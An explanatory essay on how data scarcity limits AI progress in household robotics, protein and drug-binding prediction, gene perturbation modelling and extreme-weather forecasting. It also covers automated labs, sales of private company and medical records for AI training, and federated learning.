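A household robot has to work in rooms that nobody recorded. In one of the best tests of this, Xiaomi had robots store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. The robots had trained on these four chores, but not in the test rooms or with the test objects. Xiaomi had limited computing, so it used only about 20,000 hours of its hand-held recordings to measure how much they helped.

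| Hand-held recordings used | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

With all 20,000 hours, a network about twice as large raised the result to 79 per cent. Storing shoes improved most, from no successes without the hand-held recordings to 92 per cent with the larger network.

The Xiaomi model also learned new chores from few examples. After an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per chore, it succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts at packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded in 40 per cent. Each model had only ten attempts at each chore, so the figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

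Ma and colleagues tested a real robot on four tasks it had learned, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, after changing the tablecloth and the lighting. A model trained without the video of people succeeded once in 40 attempts, while a model trained with it succeeded 27 times.

Robots do much worse at tasks they have not seen demonstrated. Ma and colleagues gave a real robot 20 such tasks, each with a picture of the desired result. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time after training on robot recordings alone, and 30.5 per cent after training that included 45,938 hours of recordings of people. GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations, but it may still fail at those tasks on nearly every attempt.

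Even with demonstrations, robots often fail at complicated work. RoboDojo, a simulated test with 42 tasks, includes precise movements, long sequences and instructions that are new to the robot. Xiaomi's model succeeded 14 per cent of the time overall and less than 4 per cent on the new instructions. Among the models of ordinary design that Ma and colleagues list, the best scored 18 per cent.

More recordings would not fix all of these failures. Some RoboDojo tasks require a robot to remember what it saw earlier, and the model that Ma and colleagues tested had no memory for this. It succeeded at 6 per cent of those tasks, compared with 47 per cent for a rival model, DM0.5. Ma and colleagues attribute a substantial part of their model's poor overall score to its basic design, which also lacked any special means of reasoning.

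Robotics has so far developed in the order Reed would predict. Robots got better at handling objects in unfamiliar rooms once companies had recorded people handling objects, and those recordings were still needed even with the strongest language models. A robot that learned mostly in simulation and then worked reliably in ordinary homes would be evidence against Reed's view, but none of these results comes close.

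But companies made large collections of recordings within months, without waiting for robots to spread through the economy. They paid people to carry grippers and wear cameras, or used video that was already online. Reed expected that collecting such data, and learning by trial and error how to use it, would add years. Robotics suggests that the collecting itself can go much faster, at least for everyday tasks that almost anyone can demonstrate. Recording surgeons or chip engineers would be harder, because there are far fewer of them and their employers may refuse.

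Turning the recordings into reliable robots could take much longer. In Xiaomi's test, each doubling of the hand-held recordings removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that continued, the robot would need about 15 more doublings to fail only once in 100 attempts, for a total of around 800 million hours, or 90,000 years. This is very close to Goldberg's figure, but the match is partly luck, since the estimate extrapolates very far from three results on four chores. Still, it suggests that companies are unlikely to get from 75 to 99 per cent success by buying recordings alone. They would need methods that learn more from each hour, or robots that are already useful enough at work to learn from their own mistakes.

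## Biology and extreme weather: predicting beyond what has been measured

Nobody knows how an untested drug will fit into a protein, or what a cell will do when two of its genes change at once, so a company can't pay people to demonstrate the answer, as it can pay them to fold towels for a robot's training data. Someone has to run an experiment, because no program can confirm a guess the way Lean confirms a mathematical proof. Predicting storms stronger than any on record is a similar problem, except that forecasters can't run the experiment and have to wait for the storm. AI systems can help with such questions only if what they learned from existing measurements applies to cases unlike the ones measured.

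### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape usually requires firing X-rays at crystals of the protein or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, which can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from the order of their amino acids almost as accurately as experiments could measure them.

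Since 1971, scientists have deposited structures they have measured in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000 of them. The archive's American managers have put the average cost of a structure at around $100,000, so measuring those 170,000 again would cost roughly $17 billion, close to the cost of recording Goldberg's 876 million hours for robots at $20 an hour. DeepMind paid for none of the original measurements, most of which public funders had paid for over five decades for other reasons.

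AlphaFold2 also used the sequences of related proteins, which are far more plentiful. Suppose two amino acids far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can line up versions of the same protein from thousands of species, look for positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain touch.

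Biologists have sequenced billions of proteins. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues credit these sequences for AlphaFold2's success with difficult proteins that had no relatives in the structure archive (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026). AlphaFold2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have few known relatives in any species.

DeepMind also added synthetic data. It used an early version of the system to predict the structures of about 350,000 sequences, discarded the parts that looked unreliable, and drew about three quarters of the final training examples from the rest. Reed could fairly reply that fifty years of measurement had to come first. But AlphaFold2 went well beyond those measurements, because a second, much cheaper kind of data contained indirect information about the same structures.

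AlphaFold2's predicted structures have been useful in practice. Researchers have used them to look for molecules that bind to a protein. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, they found about as many molecules, of similar quality, as they did using structures measured in the laboratory.

### Drug molecules unlike the known ones

Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold3 and several similar models predict the shape of the protein and the position of the drug molecule together. Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of these models on 2,600 combinations of proteins and small molecules published after the models' training data ended in September 2021.

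They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its true position (a little more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms) and its distances from the surrounding protein were also accurate. For each combination, they then found the most similar one in the training data. Their similarity score ran from 0 to 100 and depended on how much of the pocket the two shared and how closely the molecules overlapped.

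All four models did worse on combinations that were less like anything in their training data. They got the shape of the pocket roughly right about nine times out of ten, and mostly failed when a molecule sat in a familiar pocket in an unfamiliar way. Unfamiliar combinations don't seem to be inherently harder, because an older physics-based program did about equally well on them and on familiar ones. However, the researchers gave that program the true shape of the protein, which nobody searching for a new drug would have in advance.

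For familiar combinations, a very simple method came close to AlphaFold3 when judged by the molecule's position alone. The method took the most similar known structure and placed the new molecule where the old one had been. This suggests that the models were largely reproducing positions from their training data, which is how Škrinjar and colleagues interpret their results.

More data of the usual kind made little difference. Boltz-2, the successor to one of the four models, had over 25,000 more structures to train on, 20 months' worth. At $100,000 each, that is about $2.5 billion of laboratory work. More of the test combinations therefore resembled something in the training data, but Boltz-2 was no better than its predecessor at those that didn't.

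The kind of data matters more. The models did somewhat better on molecules that appear over 100 times in the archive, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes need. These occur in a wide range of proteins, while a typical drug-like molecule appears in only a few. Ma and colleagues found something similar with robots, which learned more from an hour of video when the recordings covered more tasks and places. OpenBind, a research consortium, plans to measure many structures chosen to fill such gaps, and drug companies already hold many unpublished ones. But Škrinjar and colleagues doubt that more structures will be enough without better-designed models. Models can also learn about proteins from billions of related sequences, but the current ones use no comparable second source of information about drugs.

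Ordinary tests miss much of the weakness because many of their examples resemble the training data. About 75 per cent of the molecules in the new combinations scored above 50 for similarity to the training data, even though all of them were published after it. In PoseBusters, a widely used test, 87 per cent of the combinations passed that score. A separate comparison, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, found that the newer models generally beat older methods but also had trouble with new binding positions.

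### How a cell responds when a gene changes

Drug developers also want to know what happens inside a cell when they switch a gene on or off. Machines can now measure how active thousands of genes are in a single cell. Several teams have trained large models on such measurements from tens of millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect one another.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared five of these large models and two other deep-learning models with some deliberately crude rules. The first test used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted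 the results for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this five times with different random halves.

One of the crude rules simply added up the effects of the two genes:

activity after changing A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity with no change

The activities are on a logarithmic scale, so if changing A doubles the activity of some third gene and changing B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models made substantially larger errors than it did.

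Adding the effects of single genes can't predict surprises, such as two genes partly cancelling each other's effects, which are often what interests biologists most. About 5,000 of the 124,000 effects in the data were surprising in this way, but the models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer. For two haemoglobin genes that each have a strong effect alone, most of the models predicted that changing both would do almost nothing.

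In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody had changed in the training data. None of the models consistently did better than predicting the average response every time. The best method was a simple linear model that used the results of similar experiments on another type of cell. Information from the huge collections of undisturbed cells was only slightly more useful to the linear model than random numbers.

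A likely reason is that measurements of undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes cause others to change. Like the game commentary Reed describes, these measurements are about the right subject but leave out the actions and their results. Tens of millions of undisturbed cells therefore gave the models a lot of data but little information about what they had to predict.

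Other researchers have found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, reported that a simple method devised at the drug company Pfizer did better than the leading deep-learning models. *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for a related task, predicting how an untested group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

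The main reply is that these comparisons measure the wrong thing. Much of the difference between treated and untreated cells may be common to all treatments, so predicting the average response can give a small error yet be useless for telling treatments apart. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that large models do better on some newer measures and considers the matter unsettled. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, a type of cell that the makers of one model had left out of its training data.

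Some newer models learn mainly from experiments in which researchers changed something, and they have done better. The model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* combines many such experiments and predicted the results of experiments outside its training data better than several earlier methods. Companies and institutes are also producing much more of this data. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, contains measurements of over 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines after about 1,100 drug treatments. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called State on more than 100 million treated cells. It reported that, on large datasets, State was over 30 per cent better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different treatments. This fits the result from the linear model, which also improved when trained on the right kind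 of experiment.

Experiments can't cover everything, however. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs. A laboratory that tested 10,000 pairs a day would need about 55 years to test them all once, in one type of cell. Biologists will therefore need models that can predict most pairs from a small sample, but the models in the 2025 comparison could not predict the surprising ones.

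### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather is extremely well recorded. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere since the mid-twentieth century that combines observations with a physical simulation. A model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then repeats the prediction to forecast several days ahead. For ordinary weather, the best AI models are at least as accurate as the best physical simulations and run far faster. But the most destructive storms are rare, so the models have few examples of them to learn from.

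In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed strong storms from that data, then tested the model on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind. This simulated a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but missing from the records.

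A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot of the atmosphere from the training data in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a version with a random quarter removed instead, to check that any failure wasn't just due to having less data.

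| What the training data lacked | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Every storm tested there grew stronger, some to Category 5 |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Every storm tested there grew stronger, some to Category 5 |

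The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points. They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each cyclone. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in one day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions showed pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken, with pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

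That version forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of cyclones as well as the others did. Forecasters could not have told from its average accuracy that it would miss a catastrophic storm. The six models that Sharma and colleagues tested on strange programming languages posed a similar problem, since they looked almost equal on an ordinary test.

The versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better. In the Western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong cyclones matched the fully trained version on three of the 13 storms. It had presumably learned from strong cyclones in other oceans how such storms develop.

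Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training data for all five versions included many of these storms, with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. But they draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. FourCastNet's skill carried over between storms that work in the same way, even in different oceans, but not between storms that only had similar pressures.

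This is encouraging for fields with few records, as long as people have measured the same process elsewhere. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that the researchers reached the same conclusion about Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, which had no precedent there but did in other regions. The result is less encouraging for conditions with no precedent anywhere, which a warmer climate may bring.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards should balance the forces that push it outwards:

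g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balance holds in ERA5, but in the forecasts it broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even in the version trained on all the data. So FourCastNet could forecast strong storms without having learned this law, which may be partly why it couldn't predict how a stronger storm would behave.

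Newer models have improved on much of this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them with the physical simulation that the European weather centre uses for its forecasts. All four produce many possible forecasts instead of one. For about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones from 2025, an AI model called FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physical simulation did. Another AI model, GenCast, did so for 78 per cent.

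Both still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical simulation stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data on average. Some of this error probably comes from the ERA5 records, which understate the peak winds of cyclones. Developers had trained both models further on more accurate data, but the storms they forecast were still similar in strength to those in ERA5. The two models had otherwise learned more of the physics than FourCastNet had. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the weak winds, wind and pressure were related in the forecasts much as in the reference data.

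The training data for these models included strong cyclones, so the comparison doesn't repeat the experiment by Sun and colleagues. AI models also forecast a cyclone's path better than its strength, which makes sense because the path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Unusual paths are harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes tests of Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model was more accurate than physical simulations overall but less accurate for the few storms that turned suddenly. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues likewise reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that physical simulations still did better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

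Developers can't buy more examples of the worst storms. By the measure Sun and colleagues used, there were 20 Category 5 cyclones in six years. Synthetic storms are one alternative. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest several uses for such storms, including as training data.

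If an AI model tends to underestimate the strength of cyclones, the synthetic cyclones it generates will probably be too weak. But the equations for the motion of air also apply to storms nobody has seen, so meteorologists can use physical simulations based on them to check or produce examples. Biologists have nothing as reliable for a whole cell, so synthetic data about cells would be much harder to trust.

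### An enzyme system found in public records

Some discoveries require no new measurements because the evidence is already in a database, unnoticed. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now a widely used gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a similar find.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Anthropic's agents searched public databases containing 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some very large viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found a family of these enzymes next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Biologists usually search such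 databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance, so the programs miss features nobody expected. According to Yoon and colleagues, Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and used some 216 million tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). That is about one token for every nine groups of proteins, so ordinary software must have done most of the filtering before a model read anything closely. People did not help the agents during the search, but they directed the analysis that followed.

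Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work but had discussed it with Claude. Mestre asked whether Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

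Nobody has published evidence that settles the dispute. Both groups quite possibly found the pattern independently, since the DNA was public. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many people in the field already knew about these systems. But if information about the Copenhagen work had somehow reached Claude, the search would be much weaker evidence that AI systems can find something new by themselves.

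Other biologists objected that the find was too slight to count as a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes the view that finding a strange group of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't know what this system does, and Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active.

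Public databases probably contain many more such patterns, but the databases double in size about every four years and experts don't have time to examine them. This lack of time limits the search for candidates, and AI systems can do much of the searching. Somebody still has to put a candidate in a living cell to find out what it does.

### How much time experiments take

Better predictions can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. In 2026 Anthropic had its models design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40 per cent of the designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that people had entered in an earlier competition. That increase cuts the average number of designs a laboratory has to test to find one that works from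 27 to two or three.

Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that each round of this work takes weeks whatever software the designer uses. Suppose designing a binder used to take two months and testing it takes three weeks. Instantaneous design would make the whole process a little less than four times as fast.

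Automated laboratories could shorten the testing. A robot can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a technician, and can handle thousands of samples at once. Software can choose the next experiments as soon as the results arrive. People do all the work in Anthropic's own laboratory, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude may run the equipment one day.

Checking the results was a problem in an early attempt in chemistry. In 2023 the team running the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that it had made no new materials, partly because its software had misidentified some of the products. An automated laboratory that misidentified its products would add errors to a training set faster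 than people could find them.

Robots also can't speed up the biology. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and a study of ageing in mice can take two or three years. Running more experiments at once helps when they are independent, as when a laboratory tests 10,000 pairs of genes, but much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Trials in people are even slower. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, said that AI could not speed up clinical trials. Better predictions could still save years by helping researchers avoid trials of drugs that would fail. But they would not show whether a new medicine causes harm after twenty years unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicts the harm. To confirm that the sign is reliable, researchers would need long-term records from patients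 who took similar medicines, and hospitals and drug companies hold most of those records.

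## Whether owners of private records will let AI learn from them

Many organisations besides hospitals and drug companies have useful records that outsiders can't see. Insurers keep files on claims they suspected were false, and nearly every office has years of email. These records cover many kinds of work that the public internet hardly describes. An AI company could use them without inventing a better learning method or filming anyone, but it would need the owners' permission.

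### Why owners refuse

Davidson's explanation in the Forethought essay starts with the many companies that make money because they know things their rivals don't. If an insurer let an AI company train on its claims files, the AI company could sell the resulting model to every other insurer. Davidson says AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Many records also contain confidential information about other people, such as a law firm's clients or a hospital's patients. European data protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, and a company usually can't reuse the data for an unrelated purpose. SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct start-ups to train its Grok models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that in Europe a defunct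 company can't sell data it never had a right to. American law is looser. For example, hospitals may share medical records without patients' consent once they have removed the identifying details.

Davidson doubts that the law is a strong barrier, because companies already hand sensitive data to cloud providers under standard agreements, though he accepts that it could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries. But a cloud provider only stores and processes the data, while an AI company would keep what its model learned from it.

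Owners may also not trust an AI company to keep its word, since they can't inspect a model to see what data it was trained on. Employees have reason to object too, because their messages may help train their replacements. Some chief executives would turn down a good price because they want to keep running their business.

### Reading a record and training on it

Standard business contracts reflect these worries. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training models on business customers' material. OpenAI and Google Cloud promised not to train on such material unless the customer agreed. Individuals get less protection. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from its consumer plans unless the user opted out. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern how AI companies use what people confide in a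 chatbot, so protection depends largely on the companies' promises.

These business contracts still let a model read the customer's records. When an accountant asks a model about a ledger, the software puts the ledger into the model's input, or just the relevant passages, found by a search program, if the ledger is too long. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas anything a model learns in training becomes available to everyone who uses it. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and developers have no reliable way to remove what a model learned from one customer's files without retraining it.

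A company that forbids training can therefore still use AI for its own work. It only prevents AI from learning from its records and using the lessons elsewhere. In the Kalamang experiment, a model learned a fair amount of a language just from 18,000 words of examples in its input. If in-context learning improves as much as Davidson expects, a system might learn a company's work by reading its files, without the company ever allowing training. But the system would start with no experience from other companies. An AI company that wanted to sell a model already skilled at insurance would still need some insurers to let it train on their records.

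### Buying the secret, or keeping the model private

In the first of two kinds of deal Davidson suggests, the owner sells its advantage outright. Suppose an insurer expects future profits worth $1 billion, and its files would add $5 billion to the value of a model that the whole economy uses. Any price between the two would leave both sides better off, and the AI company could pay in its own shares. Davidson thinks owners refuse today because AI can't yet get nearly that much value out of their data. This makes his argument hard to test, since he expects refusals now and sales later.

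In the second deal, which he finds more convincing, the AI company trains a separate copy of its model on the owner's data and lets only the owner use it. The owner keeps its advantage, which now comes from the model as well as from what its employees know.

Davidson concedes that a model would learn more slowly from one company than from many. How much this matters depends on the company's size. A company with 1,000 people in the same job could supply all 330 person-years in his four-month recording plan. A company with 20 would supply fewer than seven in that time, or about two apprenticeships. An emergency that each worker meets once in ten years would probably not appear in the smaller company's records. So private models could suit a large bank much better than a small builder, even if AI learned as efficiently as people do.

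Someone also has to enforce the agreement. An AI company could break it without copying any files, for example by using the private model to write practice tasks for its next public one. Regulators have sometimes acted against companies that misuse data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos after misleading them. That case was unusually clear because the company had trained on the photos directly. Davidson suggests training inside the owner's computer systems so that the data never leave. An owner that trusts nobody could download a freely available model and do the training itself. Patel estimates that such a model would be only about four months behind the best private ones.

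### When one owner holds out

A note to the Forethought essay explains why owners might refuse to sell their data even though everyone could gain. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for an imaginary sandwich industry, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company controls the one scarce ingredient and takes $4. That leaves at most $1 for the two sellers, who used to earn $2 between them, so no pair wants to sell alone. A deal among all three isn't stable either, because at least one of them would get $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is.

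The AI company could avoid the problem by making every contract void unless all three companies sign. A company that refused would then earn $1 as before, so it would do better to accept $2.50. Investors buying a company often make offers on similar terms. But this would be hard to arrange for hundreds of companies, and competition authorities might object to a contract that bound a whole industry.

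The example also assumes that each company's data are indispensable, but rival companies often have similar records. Once an AI company has the files of three airlines, a fourth airline's files add less, so each airline has a reason to sell before the others do. Davidson makes the related point that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the rest will find it very hard not to. Competition puts much less pressure on public hospitals and government offices, which rarely go out of business.

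### What failed companies have sold

Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". In 2026, most of the companies selling their records no longer had a business to protect. The largest known sale is of internal records from Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier that stopped flying in May. Google won them at a bankruptcy auction in August for $10 million, according to Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The next-highest bidder, Mercor, offered $7.5 million. The records included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, audits, presentations and financial databases, but no passenger profiles.

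That is less than two cents a message, and the true price may be lower. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing in November put the total at 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. This is a modest amount of text. If a message averages 50 tokens, the original 600 million messages contain about 30 billion tokens, or roughly 0.14 per cent of the 22 trillion in the K2 Team's pre-training set. Google presumably wanted the archive for what it covers, since hardly any public text shows how an airline's staff deal with a day of cancelled flights.

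Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) pointed out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the sale agreement protected consumers' privacy but did not mention employees'. Google said a third party would remove all personal information before it received the data. In a letter published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026), members of Congress replied that removing names doesn't necessarily make records anonymous. An AI system might still identify someone in a small group of workers by combining messages with details such as where a crew was based. The flight attendants' union objected to the sale in court.

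Google then accepted stricter terms, which cleared the way for the sale (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). It agreed not to take employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary and safety records or identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, will review the data after identifying details are removed, and Google may not try to identify anyone. The union called this a historic win (Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, 2026, *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants*). A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The workers' resistance therefore changed what Google could buy and delayed the sale by about three months, but did not prevent it.

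Failed start-ups sell smaller archives. SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, began selling their data in April 2026. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) reports that it has made more than 150 deals and that over $10 million is expected to go back to start-ups by the end of the year. One founder got about $25,000 for his code and expected about $15,000 more for the company's messages and documents. According to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, prices typically range from $10,000 to $100,000 and are higher for companies in health care or finance.

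These archives can show how someone solved a problem, including the steps that public text leaves out. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The complaint is in a support ticket, the engineers' guesses about the cause are in the chat, the solution is in an email, and the correction is in the code history. Surge uses such archives to build RL environments in which models practise office work.

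Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on real work records helps. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released a test comparing them with the alternatives. The head of Surge's work on environments thinks one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and deep enough.

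### Companies that are still in business

Companies that expect to stay in business have been less willing to sell their records. Warmly, an AI start-up, agreed in June to be bought by the software company HubSpot. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that Warmly's chief executive, Maximus Greenwald, then received four offers of up to $300,000 for the company's code and internal communications and turned them all down. But Protege, a data broker, told The Information that its sales had risen from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. Most deals stay secret, so the refusals reported in the press may not be typical.

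In June, Google also invited some developers of popular Android apps to sell it copies of their code, including abandoned projects. SmarterArticles reports that the offer was not exclusive and that developers would keep all their rights. App makers would give up much less this way than in an outright sale like Davidson's, because customers pay for the working app and rarely for the code itself.

Other AI companies get work records from the people who produced them. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real files from their past and present jobs, after removing anything confidential. Contractors must therefore judge what their employer would consider secret, and the employer may never learn that the files were shared.

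An AI company that is also a large employer can record its own staff. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to use the recordings to teach its models to use computers the way people do. This is close to Davidson's plan for recording office workers, and Meta has far more than 1,000 office workers. However, they mostly do the kinds of work that AI companies already know best. Recording nurses or loss adjusters would need another employer's agreement.

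### Medical records

Some of the largest private collections that researchers have used to train AI are medical. The software company Epic runs Cosmos, a pool of patient records with the names removed. In 2025, researchers at Epic, Microsoft and Yale trained a model called CoMET on the histories of 118 million of these patients. The histories contained 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. CoMET learned to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next token.

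The researchers tested CoMET on 78 tasks, including predicting diagnoses and how long patients would stay in hospital. It generally did as well as or better than models trained for a single task. Its predictions also improved steadily with more data and a larger network. Hospitals that contribute records to Cosmos can use the pooled records for their own research. This reduces the incentive to withhold records, because a hospital that does so loses access to everyone else's.

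In a similar project in England, researchers in London trained a model called Foresight on records covering 57 million people, nearly the whole population. The records stayed inside a secure system run by the National Health Service (NHS), and the researchers could use the model only for work related to Covid-19. In 2025 bodies representing family doctors complained that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model on patient data they had supplied for research on the pandemic. NHS England paused the project.

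The doctors were objecting to how the NHS had used the data, not to a leak, so stronger security would not have satisfied them. Researchers can avoid this dispute if patients have agreed in advance. Delphi-2M, a model published in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on the records of about 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a research project whose members consent to such studies. It predicts a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. When researchers tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without further training, it was only slightly less accurate than in the UK.

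These models learn what happens to patients, including their diagnoses and treatments, but not how to examine a child who won't sit still, because nobody writes that down in a medical record. Access to hospital files would therefore provide much of the data AI lacks for predicting illness, but only a small part of what it lacks for nursing.

### Training on data that stay with their owners

An AI company can also send the model to the records. In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, several owners train one model together without showing one another their data. A central computer first sends every owner a copy of the same model. Each owner trains its copy on its own records for a while and sends back only the changed parameters. The central computer averages the copies, giving more weight to owners with more records:

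new parameter = sum over owners of (owner's records ÷ all records) × owner's parameter

Suppose one hospital has 3,000 records and another has 1,000. If training moves one parameter to 0.50 at the first and 0.70 at the second, the new value is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.55. The computer sends the averaged model out again, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

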